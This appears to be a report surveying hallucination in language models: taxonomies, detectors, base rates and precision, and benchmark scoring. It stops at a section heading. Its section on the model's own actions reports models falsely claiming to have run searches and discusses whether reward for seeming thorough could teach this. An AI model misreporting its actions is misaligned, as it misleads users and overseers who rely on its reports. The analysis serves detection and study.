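# Hallucination in large language models: its types, how it is detected, and why filters miss new patterns

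## How language models produce false statements and how filters are scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its answers to questions read as if a person had written them, but they sometimes contain false information, such as a wrong date, a book that does not exist, or a report of a search the model never ran. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. No developer has yet built a general-purpose model free of them, so some operators add a filter, a second program that scores each answer and blocks suspicious ones. People build filters largely from errors they have already collected, but models and their uses keep changing, so new errors may not resemble the old ones.

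### One token at a time

A model does not compose an answer as a whole. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and then the calculation starts again on the longer text. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that compares hallucination detectors, write the probability of an answer $A$ to a question $Q$ as a product:

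$$P(A \mid Q) = \prod_{j=k+1}^{k+a} P(q_j \mid q_1, \dots, q_{j-1})$$

The question takes up tokens 1 to $k$, and the answer takes up the next $a$ tokens. Each factor in the product is the probability of one token given all the text before it. The product has no term for facts outside the text, and the sampling step does not check whether the answer is true. A model with a search tool can add new documents to the preceding text, which often helps, but it then generates its answer the same way.

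The probabilities come from training on huge amounts of text, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text carries no true-or-false labels. Large models rarely misspell because spelling follows regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that always answers will get some birthdays wrong. When the OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot about one of their group, Adam Tauman Kalai, it gave three different wrong titles for his doctoral dissertation and three wrong dates for his birthday.

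A model can also decline to answer, since it can generate "I don't know" like any other string of tokens. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI reported that its model gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and gave a wrong answer 26% of the time. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. The two models were right about equally often (22% and 24%), so almost all of the difference in errors came from how often they declined.

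A language model passes each token through dozens of stacked layers before it produces probabilities for the next token. The lists of numbers that these layers compute are called activations. A person cannot read activations as text, as Raschka notes in a post on the design of OpenAI's Astra model, but a second program can search them for patterns that accompany errors.

### What counts as a hallucination

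Here, a hallucination is output that a model presents as true or supported but that is false, or unsupported by the model's input or training data. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) also includes fluency in its definition, because a current model's false sentences are usually as well formed as its true ones. Earlier, simpler language models often produced nonsense that any reader could spot.

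The definition doesn't specify what the output should agree with. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give a model a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and ask where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might count that as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone designing a test has to specify its reference for truth and which source takes precedence in a conflict. People who train a filter on labelled answers therefore also train it on the labellers' choice of reference.

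A *hallucination pattern* is a recurring error within a type of hallucination, recognisable by what the model invents, the task, and the surface signs. One example is a legal brief that cites a non-existent court ruling with a plausible case name and page number. A *new pattern* is one absent from the examples or category list used to build a particular filter, so a pattern that researchers have discussed for years can still be new to a filter whose makers left it out. Some patterns are new to everyone. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented the action as a search.

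### What a detector has to work with

A *detector* scores how likely an output is to be a hallucination. A *filter* combines a detector with a threshold and a rule for blocking, flagging or rewriting outputs that score above it. Li and colleagues sort detectors by how much of the model they need access to.

At the lowest level of access, a detector has only text. It can examine the answer, prompt the model for its confidence, or request more answers to the same question and compare them. This works on any model people can query, including commercial models whose inner workings are private. The next level adds the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, which only some providers expose. The third level adds the model's activations and usually requires having a copy of the model. Detectors at this level often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained on those activations.

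Detectors with more access to a model do not necessarily score higher on average. Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors over 17 datasets and scored them with AUROC (defined in the next part), where guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. On the small open model Llama 3.2 3B, the text-only detectors averaged 66.07%, those using token probabilities 66.47%, and those using internal signals 65.91%. Scores for the internal-signal detectors ranged from 56.67% to 75.45%. Access to activations seems to make higher scores possible, but much depends on how the detector uses them.

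The levels also assume that the activations come from the model that wrote the answer. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) instead fed one model's answer into a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. This probe located the token where a hallucination begins as well as or better than probes on the original model's activations, in some cases even when the second model was smaller. If the result holds up more widely, an operator could use activations without access to the internals of the model being checked.

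### Four numbers and a base rate

Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers and 1% of them, or 1,000, are hallucinations. That 1% is the *base rate*. A filter then checks every answer. Its *recall* is the share of hallucinations it catches, here 90%, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of correct answers it flags, here 5%.

The filter catches 900 of the 1,000 hallucinations. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 correct answers, which is 4,950. That makes 5,850 flags, of which 900 are right, or about 15%. This last figure is the filter's *precision*, the share of flags that are right. With recall $r$, false alarm rate $f$ and base rate $b$,

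$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

People tend to find this result surprising. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) connects the surprise to the base-rate fallacy, which Bar-Hillel wrote about in 1980. People who commit this fallacy judge a positive test by how good the test is and forget how rare the condition is. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a filter that never flags anything would be right about 99% of these answers and would catch no hallucinations. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), a study of detectors in several languages, reports AUROC instead for this reason.

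AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucination above a random correct answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect (many papers multiply it by 100). The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and recall never falls along the way. The invented filter has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, so the area to the right of that point is at least 0.95 × 0.90, and its detector's AUROC is at least 0.855. That would be a very good score on the *OpenHalDet* benchmark, yet about 85% of the filter's flags are wrong.

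The operator can change the threshold. Suppose a stricter setting cuts false alarms to 0.5% and recall to 50%. The filter then raises 995 flags, about half of them right, and misses 500 hallucinations instead of 100. AUROC is the same at both settings because it doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen. Choosing a threshold requires labelled examples, so the threshold, like the detector, is based on errors already collected. The benchmark *HalluScan* (2026), for instance, sets it on a separate portion of its data.

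Measured results show the same gap between a good AUROC and poor flags. Gupta and Buscaldi tested their simplest probe on 10,985 tokens written by SmolLM2, a small open model. A hallucination began at 265 of them (2.4%). The probe's AUROC was 0.900, yet it found only 39% of these beginnings, and 32% of its flags were right. These counts imply a false alarm rate of about 2%, which was still enough to produce about two wrong flags for each right one. Saito and Rehmsmeier had warned about this problem in bioinformatics, where positive cases are also often rare, in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015).

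A high base rate of hallucination can also make a filter look better than it is. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. One of them, MedGemma-4B, hallucinated in 76.5% of its answers. On those answers, a detector called RadFlag had an AUROC of 37%, which is worse than guessing. It still scored 73% on a measure that averages precision across thresholds, because most of the answers were wrong.

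Base rates are lower in ordinary use, but they vary. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the 2025 release of GPT-5, reports at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of answers from gpt-5-thinking and 11.6% of answers from the faster gpt-5-main. The table shows how the invented filter, with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, would perform on 100,000 answers at each of these rates.

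| Base rate | Setting | Hallucinations caught | Correct answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | invented example | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 4.8% | gpt-5-thinking, ChatGPT prompts | 4,320 | 4,760 | 48% |
| 11.6% | gpt-5-main, ChatGPT prompts | 10,440 | 4,420 | 70% |
| 76.5% | MedGemma-4B, endoscopy questions | 68,850 | 1,175 | 98% |

Later models have moved towards the top row. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in five areas, including law and tax. In a sample of real traffic, automated monitors flagged the same model as deceptive 1.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. This category covers invented citations and false accounts of tool use. Those monitors are filters too, so some of the 1.6% may be false alarms. As models improve, if a filter's recall and false alarm rate stay the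 same, a growing share of its flags will be wrong.

Test sets seldom have the same base rate of errors as ordinary use, often by design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, and warns that error rates on such a set should be far higher than in production. Precision measured on a set like this does not carry over to deployment, though recall and the false alarm rate might.

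### When the data change

How well a detector's test score predicts its performance in use depends on *distribution shift*, a difference between the data it was built on and the data it meets in use. For example, a school might buy software for flagging machine-written essays. The vendor built it from essays about novels, written by last year's chatbots, but the pupils hand in lab reports written by this year's. The software may have earned an excellent score on the vendor's essays, but the school can infer little from that score about how well it will work on the lab reports. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) measured this effect by training a detector on nine subject areas and testing it on a tenth, repeating the process ten times. The detector performed much worse than it had originally. It did worse still on a different benchmark, where both the topics and the chatbots could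 change.

Hallucination detectors can also fail when the data differ from what they were trained on. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) examined a detector trained on summaries that mostly contained few hallucinations. The detector predicted low rates whatever the real rate was in the test data, so it flagged too few hallucinations. People also use new models for new purposes, so the questions change as well as the answers. OpenAI treats this change in use as a source of error when it tries to forecast how a model will behave after release.

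A change in the base rate alone changes precision, by the formula above, but not recall. New patterns are harder to deal with because recall is an average over whichever hallucinations the test set contained. If 200 of the 1,000 hallucinations now follow a new pattern, and the filter catches one in five of those, it catches 40 new ones and 720 of the 800 familiar ones, so recall drops from 90% to 76%.

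The operator could easily miss this. The filter still flags about 5,700 answers, and the share of flags that are right falls from 15% to 13%. Among the answers that pass, however, hallucinations rise from roughly 1 in 1,000 to 2.5 in 1,000. To detect that rise, the operator would have to check several thousand unflagged answers by hand, nearly all of them correct. That work is probably one reason why there are few direct measurements of how a deployed filter handles a new pattern, and why most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, transfer experiments, mathematics and case records. These sources bear, more or less directly, on whether a filter's score on past errors holds for new kinds of error.

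## Types of hallucinated output

Researchers classify hallucinations in several ways that share a few terms, mainly *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*, but they don't always define these terms the same way. Most of the disagreement is about whether to check the output against the text a user supplied, the facts of the world, or the model's training data.

One example can run through all the schemes. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, imagines an article stating that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary in which the FDA rejected it. Here is that error with five other outputs that a filter might have to judge:

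- A contradiction: "The FDA rejected the vaccine."
- A true addition: "Merck makes the vaccine." Merck does, but the article doesn't mention it.
- An invented study: "A trial among 9,000 Norwegian nurses found it 99% effective." No such trial exists.
- An outdated fact: "The FDA has approved it only for adults." This was true until 2023, when the FDA extended the approval to children aged one and over.
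- A broken inference: "It gained approval in 2019, so nobody received it before then." Thousands of people in Guinea received it in a trial in 2015.
- A false action report: "I checked the FDA's website, which confirms the date." The model ran no search.

Five of these appear in summaries of the article. The outdated fact appears in an answer to a user who asked who can have the vaccine and supplied no article.

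### From summaries to chatbots

The terms intrinsic and extrinsic come from research on automatic summaries, where every output can be compared with a source text. A 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues applied them to other kinds of text generation. In this older usage, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. A checker can tell them apart using only the source.

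The claim that the vaccine was rejected is therefore intrinsic. The sentence about Merck and the invented trial are both extrinsic, although only the first is true. This classification is defensible for summaries, since the reader wants to know what the article contains. It is less useful for chatbots, because users often ask a question without supplying any text for the answer to contradict.

Two other surveys from 2023 dealt with this by also comparing output with facts about the world. The benchmark paper *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes both schemes. Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into errors of factuality and errors of faithfulness. A factuality error either contradicts known facts or invents something that nobody can verify. A faithfulness error departs from the user's instructions, the context the user supplied, or the output's own logic. Zhang and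 colleagues use three types: conflicts with the input, with the model's earlier output, and with established knowledge about the world.

Both schemes can handle a question without a source. They separate the invented trial from the true sentence about Merck. Huang and colleagues' scheme also has a category for bad reasoning. The Ebola inference fits that category loosely, because its conclusion doesn't follow from its premise but doesn't contradict it either.

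Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, object to dividing errors into factuality and faithfulness. In their example, the context states that Google was founded in 2001, and the model answers 1998. The answer is factually correct but contradicts the context, and they argue that the division would automatically count it as faithful because it is correct. That seems unfair to Huang and colleagues, whose faithfulness errors include such contradictions. The objection does apply to anyone who checks answers against world facts instead of the source.

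### Separating hallucination from being wrong

Bang and colleagues object on a more basic level that the 2023 surveys should not have brought in facts about the world at all. Testing whether a statement is true requires an outside authority, which people may dispute. They define hallucination as a mismatch between a model's output and the information in its input or training data. They treat correctness about the world as a separate problem, which they call *factuality*.

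Some researchers have redefined the older terms "intrinsic hallucination" and "extrinsic hallucination". An intrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the input, which now includes unsupported additions as well as contradictions. An extrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes.

Bang and colleagues don't count an outdated answer as a hallucination if it matches the model's training data. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might give Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, which is wrong by the end of 2024 because Paris has since hosted the Games. A true answer can still be a hallucination. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and answers "Paris" when the user asks what the document says, that is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts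 the document. A description of a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist is an extrinsic hallucination.

The table runs the Ebola outputs through the four schemes. Some cells are the nearest fit, because the definitions don't settle every case.

| Output | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | intrinsic | faithfulness (context) | conflict with input | intrinsic |
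| True addition | extrinsic | faithfulness (context), if anything | conflict with input, if anything | intrinsic |
| Invented study | extrinsic | factuality (fabrication) | conflict with world knowledge | intrinsic and extrinsic |
| Outdated fact | no source, so no type | factuality (contradiction) | conflict with world knowledge | not a hallucination |
| Broken inference | extrinsic | faithfulness (logic) | conflict with world knowledge | intrinsic |
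| False action report | extrinsic | no clear place | no clear place | depends on the input |

The sentence about Merck is extrinsic under the first scheme and intrinsic under the last, so anyone who pools labelled examples from older and newer datasets could easily mix the two meanings of each term. Cossio adds to the confusion by defining extrinsic output as inconsistent with "training data or reality", two reference points that Bang and colleagues want to keep apart.

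The invented study is both an intrinsic and an extrinsic hallucination under the HalluLens definitions because it is missing from both the article and the training data. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) adopt these definitions in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* and avoid the overlap by using different data for each type. For intrinsic errors they use RAGTruth, a dataset in which models wrote from supplied documents and human annotators marked every passage that conflicted with the documents or lacked support in them, so even a true statement counts as hallucinated if the documents don't support it. For extrinsic errors they use HalluLens tasks that supply no documents.

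The newer definition of extrinsic is hard to apply because outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that nearly every advanced model has trained on it. In one task, the model answers short questions about Wikipedia articles, and in another it gives long answers. In a third, it is asked about things that don't exist and should say so. The benchmark generates new questions for each test so that a model can't have memorised them. Using Wikipedia seems a reasonable workaround, but it is only part of any model's training data, and a statement without support there may have support elsewhere.

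Bang and colleagues accept a statement if any part of the training data supports it, so a model that repeats a popular myth is not hallucinating by this definition, even though it misinforms the user. They would answer that hallucination and factual error need different remedies. Declining to answer when unsure reduces hallucination but gives the model no new facts, whereas a search tool can supply facts it lacks. That is a good reason to measure the two problems separately, but a weaker reason for an operator to let the myth through.

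From here on, this report uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" as HalluLens defines them, but keeps the broader definition of "hallucination" given at the start, which includes false statements of any origin. The outdated claim about adults is therefore a hallucination, but it is neither intrinsic nor extrinsic.

Training a filter on RAGTruth teaches it to flag the sentence about Merck, while training it on general-knowledge questions teaches it to let the sentence pass. The type of hallucination can also affect which detectors work. Hajji and colleagues found that comparing several answers to the same question helped detect extrinsic errors but generally failed on intrinsic ones.

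### Statements about the model's own actions

The model's claim to have checked the FDA's website doesn't fit well into any of the four schemes. The date is correct, but the model didn't check the website. The article, an encyclopedia and the training data don't record what the model just did, so the relevant evidence is the log of its tool calls, if there is one. If that log is part of the model's input, a labeller could call the claim intrinsic because it conflicts with the log. A chatbot without a search tool has no such log, so the labeller has to know that the model couldn't have searched.

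A false action report is a model's untrue statement about what it did, such as a claim to have run a search or test that it never ran. It is simpler to treat these reports as a separate type, defined by what the statement is about. The type includes cases where GPT-5.1 presented browser calculations as searches. The model had used the browser, so a filter that checked only for browser use would have passed the report.

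People disagree about whether a model's false reports of its own actions are hallucinations or deception. OpenAI calls them deception in its monitoring of ChatGPT traffic. The argument for this is that the model often has the information it needs to report accurately. A stranger's birthday may be absent from the training data, but when an agent falsely claims to have run a search, the log in its input shows no search. Unlike a wrong date, a false claim to have checked a fact also makes a user who believes it less likely to check again. If training rewards answers that look well researched, and the people or programs giving the reward see only the answer, a model could learn to make such claims because they are rewarded.

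The argument for calling these false reports hallucinations is that a model can produce them without intending to deceive. In ordinary text, a sentence like "I checked the website" often comes before a confirmed fact, because the people who wrote it had checked. A model that has learned to continue text can produce the same sentence in the same place, even when it has no website to check. Deception, in the usual sense, also requires a speaker to try to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false. An answer alone can't show that the model represented, while writing it, that no search had taken place.

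Both explanations may be right about different cases. If a model wrote in its reasoning that no search had run and then reported one in its answer, that would be good evidence of deception. An experiment in which false reports became more common as the reward for seeming thorough increased would also be good evidence. Without such evidence, "hallucination" is the safer word because it assumes less about the model.

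A filter should flag the false report in either case, but the dispute affects how to build one. A probe might detect that no search took place if the model's activations encode that fact; otherwise, the filter has to check the log. The choice of category also affects the statistics. Because OpenAI's deceptive category also covers invented citations, its rate in real traffic is not a rate of false action reports alone.

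### Code and agents

Models also hallucinate references in code. HalluHard, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, checks for three kinds: installation steps for packages that don't exist, imports of modules that don't exist, and calls to functions that don't exist or don't work as the model assumes. Hallucinated function calls were the most common. HalluHard suggests this is because function names appear all over the web, while the details of how a function behaves typically appear only in full source texts.

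HalluHard's judge, a language model with web search, reads the complete response because a program may define its own functions. A checker that only searched the web for each name would not find those functions and would flag correct calls to them.

An agent, meaning a model that works through a task with tools, can go wrong at more points. Suppose an agent has access to a drug regulator's database and must write a note on the Ebola vaccine:

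- It may call a tool that isn't on the list it was given.
- It may call a real tool with an approval number it made up.
- It may get a correct record dated 2019 and write 2018 in the note.
- It may report that it saved the note when the save failed.

The wrong year is an ordinary intrinsic hallucination, since the database record is part of the model's input by then, and the report of a save is a false action report. The made-up approval number is harder to classify and detect. It may never appear in the note, so a filter that reads only the finished text would miss it, even if the agent retrieved the wrong record because of it.

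Some newer tests check an agent's work instead of relying on what it reports. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes two of them in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In AutomationBench-AA, agents work in simulated versions of office software such as Gmail and Slack, and a program then inspects the state of that software. An agent that says it has updated a customer's record gets no credit unless the record has changed. Harvey LAB-AA has 120 legal tasks. Three judges check each document against the task's source files, and one material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement.

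### What a hallucination rate counts

Published hallucination rates for leading models range from a few per cent to well over half. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest rate, 4%. On HalluHard, without web search, GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode averaged 53.8%, Claude Opus 4.5 60.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 61.9%. Some of the gap may be progress, since Gemini 4 is a newer generation, but the tests also count different things and divide by different totals.

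Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version of the Artificial Analysis test. It had 6,000 questions with short, exact answers in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The model gets no documents or tools, and the instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of not knowing counts as not attempted. With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ standing for the number of responses in those four grades,

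$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Because this excludes correct answers, the rate measures how often the model guesses wrong instead of declining, not the chance that a given answer is wrong.

A model's hallucination rate, calculated as wrong answers divided by all questions it didn't answer correctly, can differ greatly from the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 50% (10 out of 20). A second model gets 20 right, gets 4 wrong and declines 76. Its hallucination rate is only 5% (4 out of 80), even though its answers are wrong more often than the first model's (4 of 24, against 10 of 90).

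Real scores show the same thing. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower hallucination rates, 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right. A rate of 26% on the remaining 84% means that it got about 22% of all questions wrong, more than it got right. On the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so about 12% of its answers were incorrect. Since it failed to get 21% of the questions right, its hallucination rate is roughly 57%. That is about fourteen times the rate of Gemini 4 Carbon, which can have got at most about 4% of all questions wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, the lowest after two Gemini 4 models, probably because it declines so often.

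The current version has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, and added others, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old. In HalluLens terms, the test measures factuality because it compares answers with an authoritative publication, not the model's training data. An outdated answer counts as wrong. Jackson and colleagues consider this fair because it rewards recent knowledge, and they note that fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on facts that first became public in 2025.

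HalluHard consists of 950 conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding, each with an opening question and two follow-ups. Outside coding, the model has to cite a source for its factual claims. The judge checks up to five claims from each response by searching the web for the cited sources and reading them, including PDFs. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. A true claim can therefore fail, as the sentence about Merck does when it appears in a summary. The headline average combines two kinds of rate. For the three areas with citations, the rate is the share of failed claims among at most 1,500. For coding, it is the share of failed responses among 600, and a single invented import is enough to fail a response.

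The tests discussed so far compare as follows. The row for PreciseWikiQA, the short-answer task in HalluLens, reflects how Agnimo and colleagues score it.

| Test | What counts as a hallucination | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | an answer that differs from the reference answer | questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined |
| HalluHard, areas with citations | a claim whose cited source is missing or doesn't support it | sampled claims |
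| HalluHard, coding | a response with any invented installation step, import or function call | all responses |
| PreciseWikiQA | an answer that differs from a reference drawn from Wikipedia | questions the model answered |
| RAGTruth | a response with at least one conflicting or unsupported passage | all responses |

Each of these rates can serve as the base rate in the precision formula only if the filter checks the same unit that the rate measures. For a filter that checks whole answers, the base rate is the share of answers with at least one error. If an answer contains 20 claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 18% of answers contain an error.

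The HalluHard results also show that an average can hide a change in the kind of error. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, but its rate on coding rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%. On research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's missing or wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but claims that their sources didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. A filter that checks whether a cited paper exists would catch a good share of the errors made without search but few of those that remain with it, because most of the remaining errors cite real papers.

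Errors can also carry over within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response appeared again in later ones. A repeated false reference is consistent with the model's earlier responses, so it would escape a filter that checks for self-contradiction, one of Zhang and colleagues' three types of hallucination.

HalluHard includes a smaller experiment with questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models struggled with the obscure items but more often declined to answer questions about the invented ones. Both kinds of question can produce extrinsic hallucinations, so a model's score for extrinsic errors depends partly on the proportion of each. A test that asked only about invented items would probably overstate how often current models decline to answer questions about little-known facts.

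Company figures are harder to interpret when the company doesn't publish the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra from September 3, 2026. The post first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, then 2%, and by the next day 4.2% again. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, moved from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the test run. A variation of that size is about as large as a 4% hallucination rate itself. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the accompanying system card doesn't give the number of test items, so outsiders can't estimate the uncertainty. Astra's 4.2% and Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% come from different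 tests, so they can't be used to rank the two models.

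## Detection by repeated answers, token probabilities and source checks

Some detectors need no labelled hallucinations for training. They score an answer by the probabilities the model gave its words, by how well it matches other answers to the same question, or by whether a document supports it. These detectors aren't limited to the errors in a training set, but each method assumes something about errors, for example that wrong answers are less probable or less consistent than right ones, or that some written source covers the claim. They miss errors that break their assumptions, whether the type of error is new or familiar. Operators also need some labelled answers to choose a threshold.

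### Token probabilities

The method that needs the least extra computation uses token probabilities the model has already computed. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model puts most of its probability on "footballer", because its training text mentioned Messi so often. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely. The model still samples one of them, which will probably be wrong.

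For a sentence of $J$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_J$, two common scores are

$$\text{average} = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} \ln p_j \qquad\qquad \text{maximum} = \max_j\,(-\ln p_j)$$

Suppose each token's score is the negative natural log of its probability, so less likely tokens score higher. A four-token sentence with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, where the last token is a year, has an average score of 0.65 and a maximum of 2.30. A sentence whose four tokens all have a probability of 0.52 has the same average but a maximum of only 0.65. The maximum is therefore better at picking out a single doubtful detail in an otherwise predictable sentence.

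A third score, entropy, also uses the probabilities of tokens that the model could have written but didn't. It is $-\sum p \ln p$ over the whole vocabulary, so it is near zero when one token has nearly all the probability and large when many tokens share it.

These scores can reflect things other than doubt about facts, such as the length of the answer. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 measures of uncertainty on three small models from 2023. On RAGTruth, where answers have to agree with supplied documents, the best signal for Llama 2 13B was the number of tokens in the answer, with an AUROC of 0.75. Longer answers have more room for errors, and the share with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every added token, so the score of a detector based on it can partly reflect length. When they compared only answers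 of similar length, this detector still worked on Mistral 7B (0.64 to 0.75) but fell to about chance or below on both Llama models.

### Comparing several answers

SelfCheckGPT needs only text, so it works on models whose providers hide the probabilities. It rests on the idea that a model with good information about a subject will give much the same facts each time, while invented facts will change from one answer to the next. The procedure has three steps:

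1. Take the answer to be checked and split it into sentences.
2. Put the same question to the model again $N$ times, with random sampling switched on.
3. Compare each sentence with each new answer and average the results.

Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing a sentence with the new answers, from counting words to asking a language model whether each new answer supports the sentence. When a language model makes the comparison, "yes" counts as 0, "no" counts as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. If 5 of 20 new answers support a claimed birth year and 15 don't, the sentence scores 0.75.

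The researchers tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found false information in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. On a score that averages precision across thresholds, guessing gets 73.0. The average token probability scored 83.2, the maximum 87.5, and SelfCheckGPT with a language model 93.4. All of these scores are high partly because most of the sentences contained false information. On a harder task, finding the entirely false sentences in passages that weren't wholly made up, guessing scored 29.7, the maximum token probability 35.9 and SelfCheckGPT 53.2. SelfCheckGPT did clearly better than the other two but still missed or wrongly flagged many sentences.

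An operator who can't see a model's token probabilities might use another model's instead. Manakul and colleagues tried this by scoring GPT-3's sentences with the average token probability from LLaMA 30B, but the method scored 75.4, barely above guessing. They suspect that a second model gives low probabilities to good sentences just because their phrasing differs from its own.

The main drawback of SelfCheckGPT is the amount of computation it needs. The passages had eight sentences on average, so checking each sentence against 20 new answers takes an average of 160 comparisons per passage. Much of this seems unnecessary, because the correlation between the method's passage scores and the human ones fell only from 0.78 to 0.76 with 4 new answers instead of 20.

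### Semantic entropy

Two answers can differ in every word and still agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring how much the meaning varies, and not the wording. Their method also has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question (they used ten).
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
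3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

For the second step, a language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" do, given the question about France's capital, so they go into one group. In the simplest version of the third step, the probability $p_c$ of a group $c$ is its share of the answers, and

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose a model answers a question about the Ebola vaccine ten times. Six answers give 2019 as the year of approval, three give 2018 and one gives 2020. Then

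$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 \approx 0.90$$

With ten samples, the score ranges from 0, when every answer gives the same year in whatever wording, to $\ln 10$, or 2.30, when every answer gives a different year. Some researchers use logarithms to base 2, which turns 0.90 into 1.30 but doesn't change how answers rank. A fuller version weights each answer by its token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

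The researchers tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The researchers withheld the background passages that came with some of the questions, because with those passages the models made too few mistakes to study.

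The grouping step can go wrong. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method split the answers into two groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

Long answers need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was its average semantic entropy across those questions. This worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

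Uncertainty measures are less reliable when the answer has to agree with a supplied text. Agnimo and colleagues found that most kinds performed moderately well or better on short factual questions but much closer to chance on RAGTruth. This may be because a model can misread a document the same way every time.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training text contained a common misconception.

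### Wrong answers that repeat

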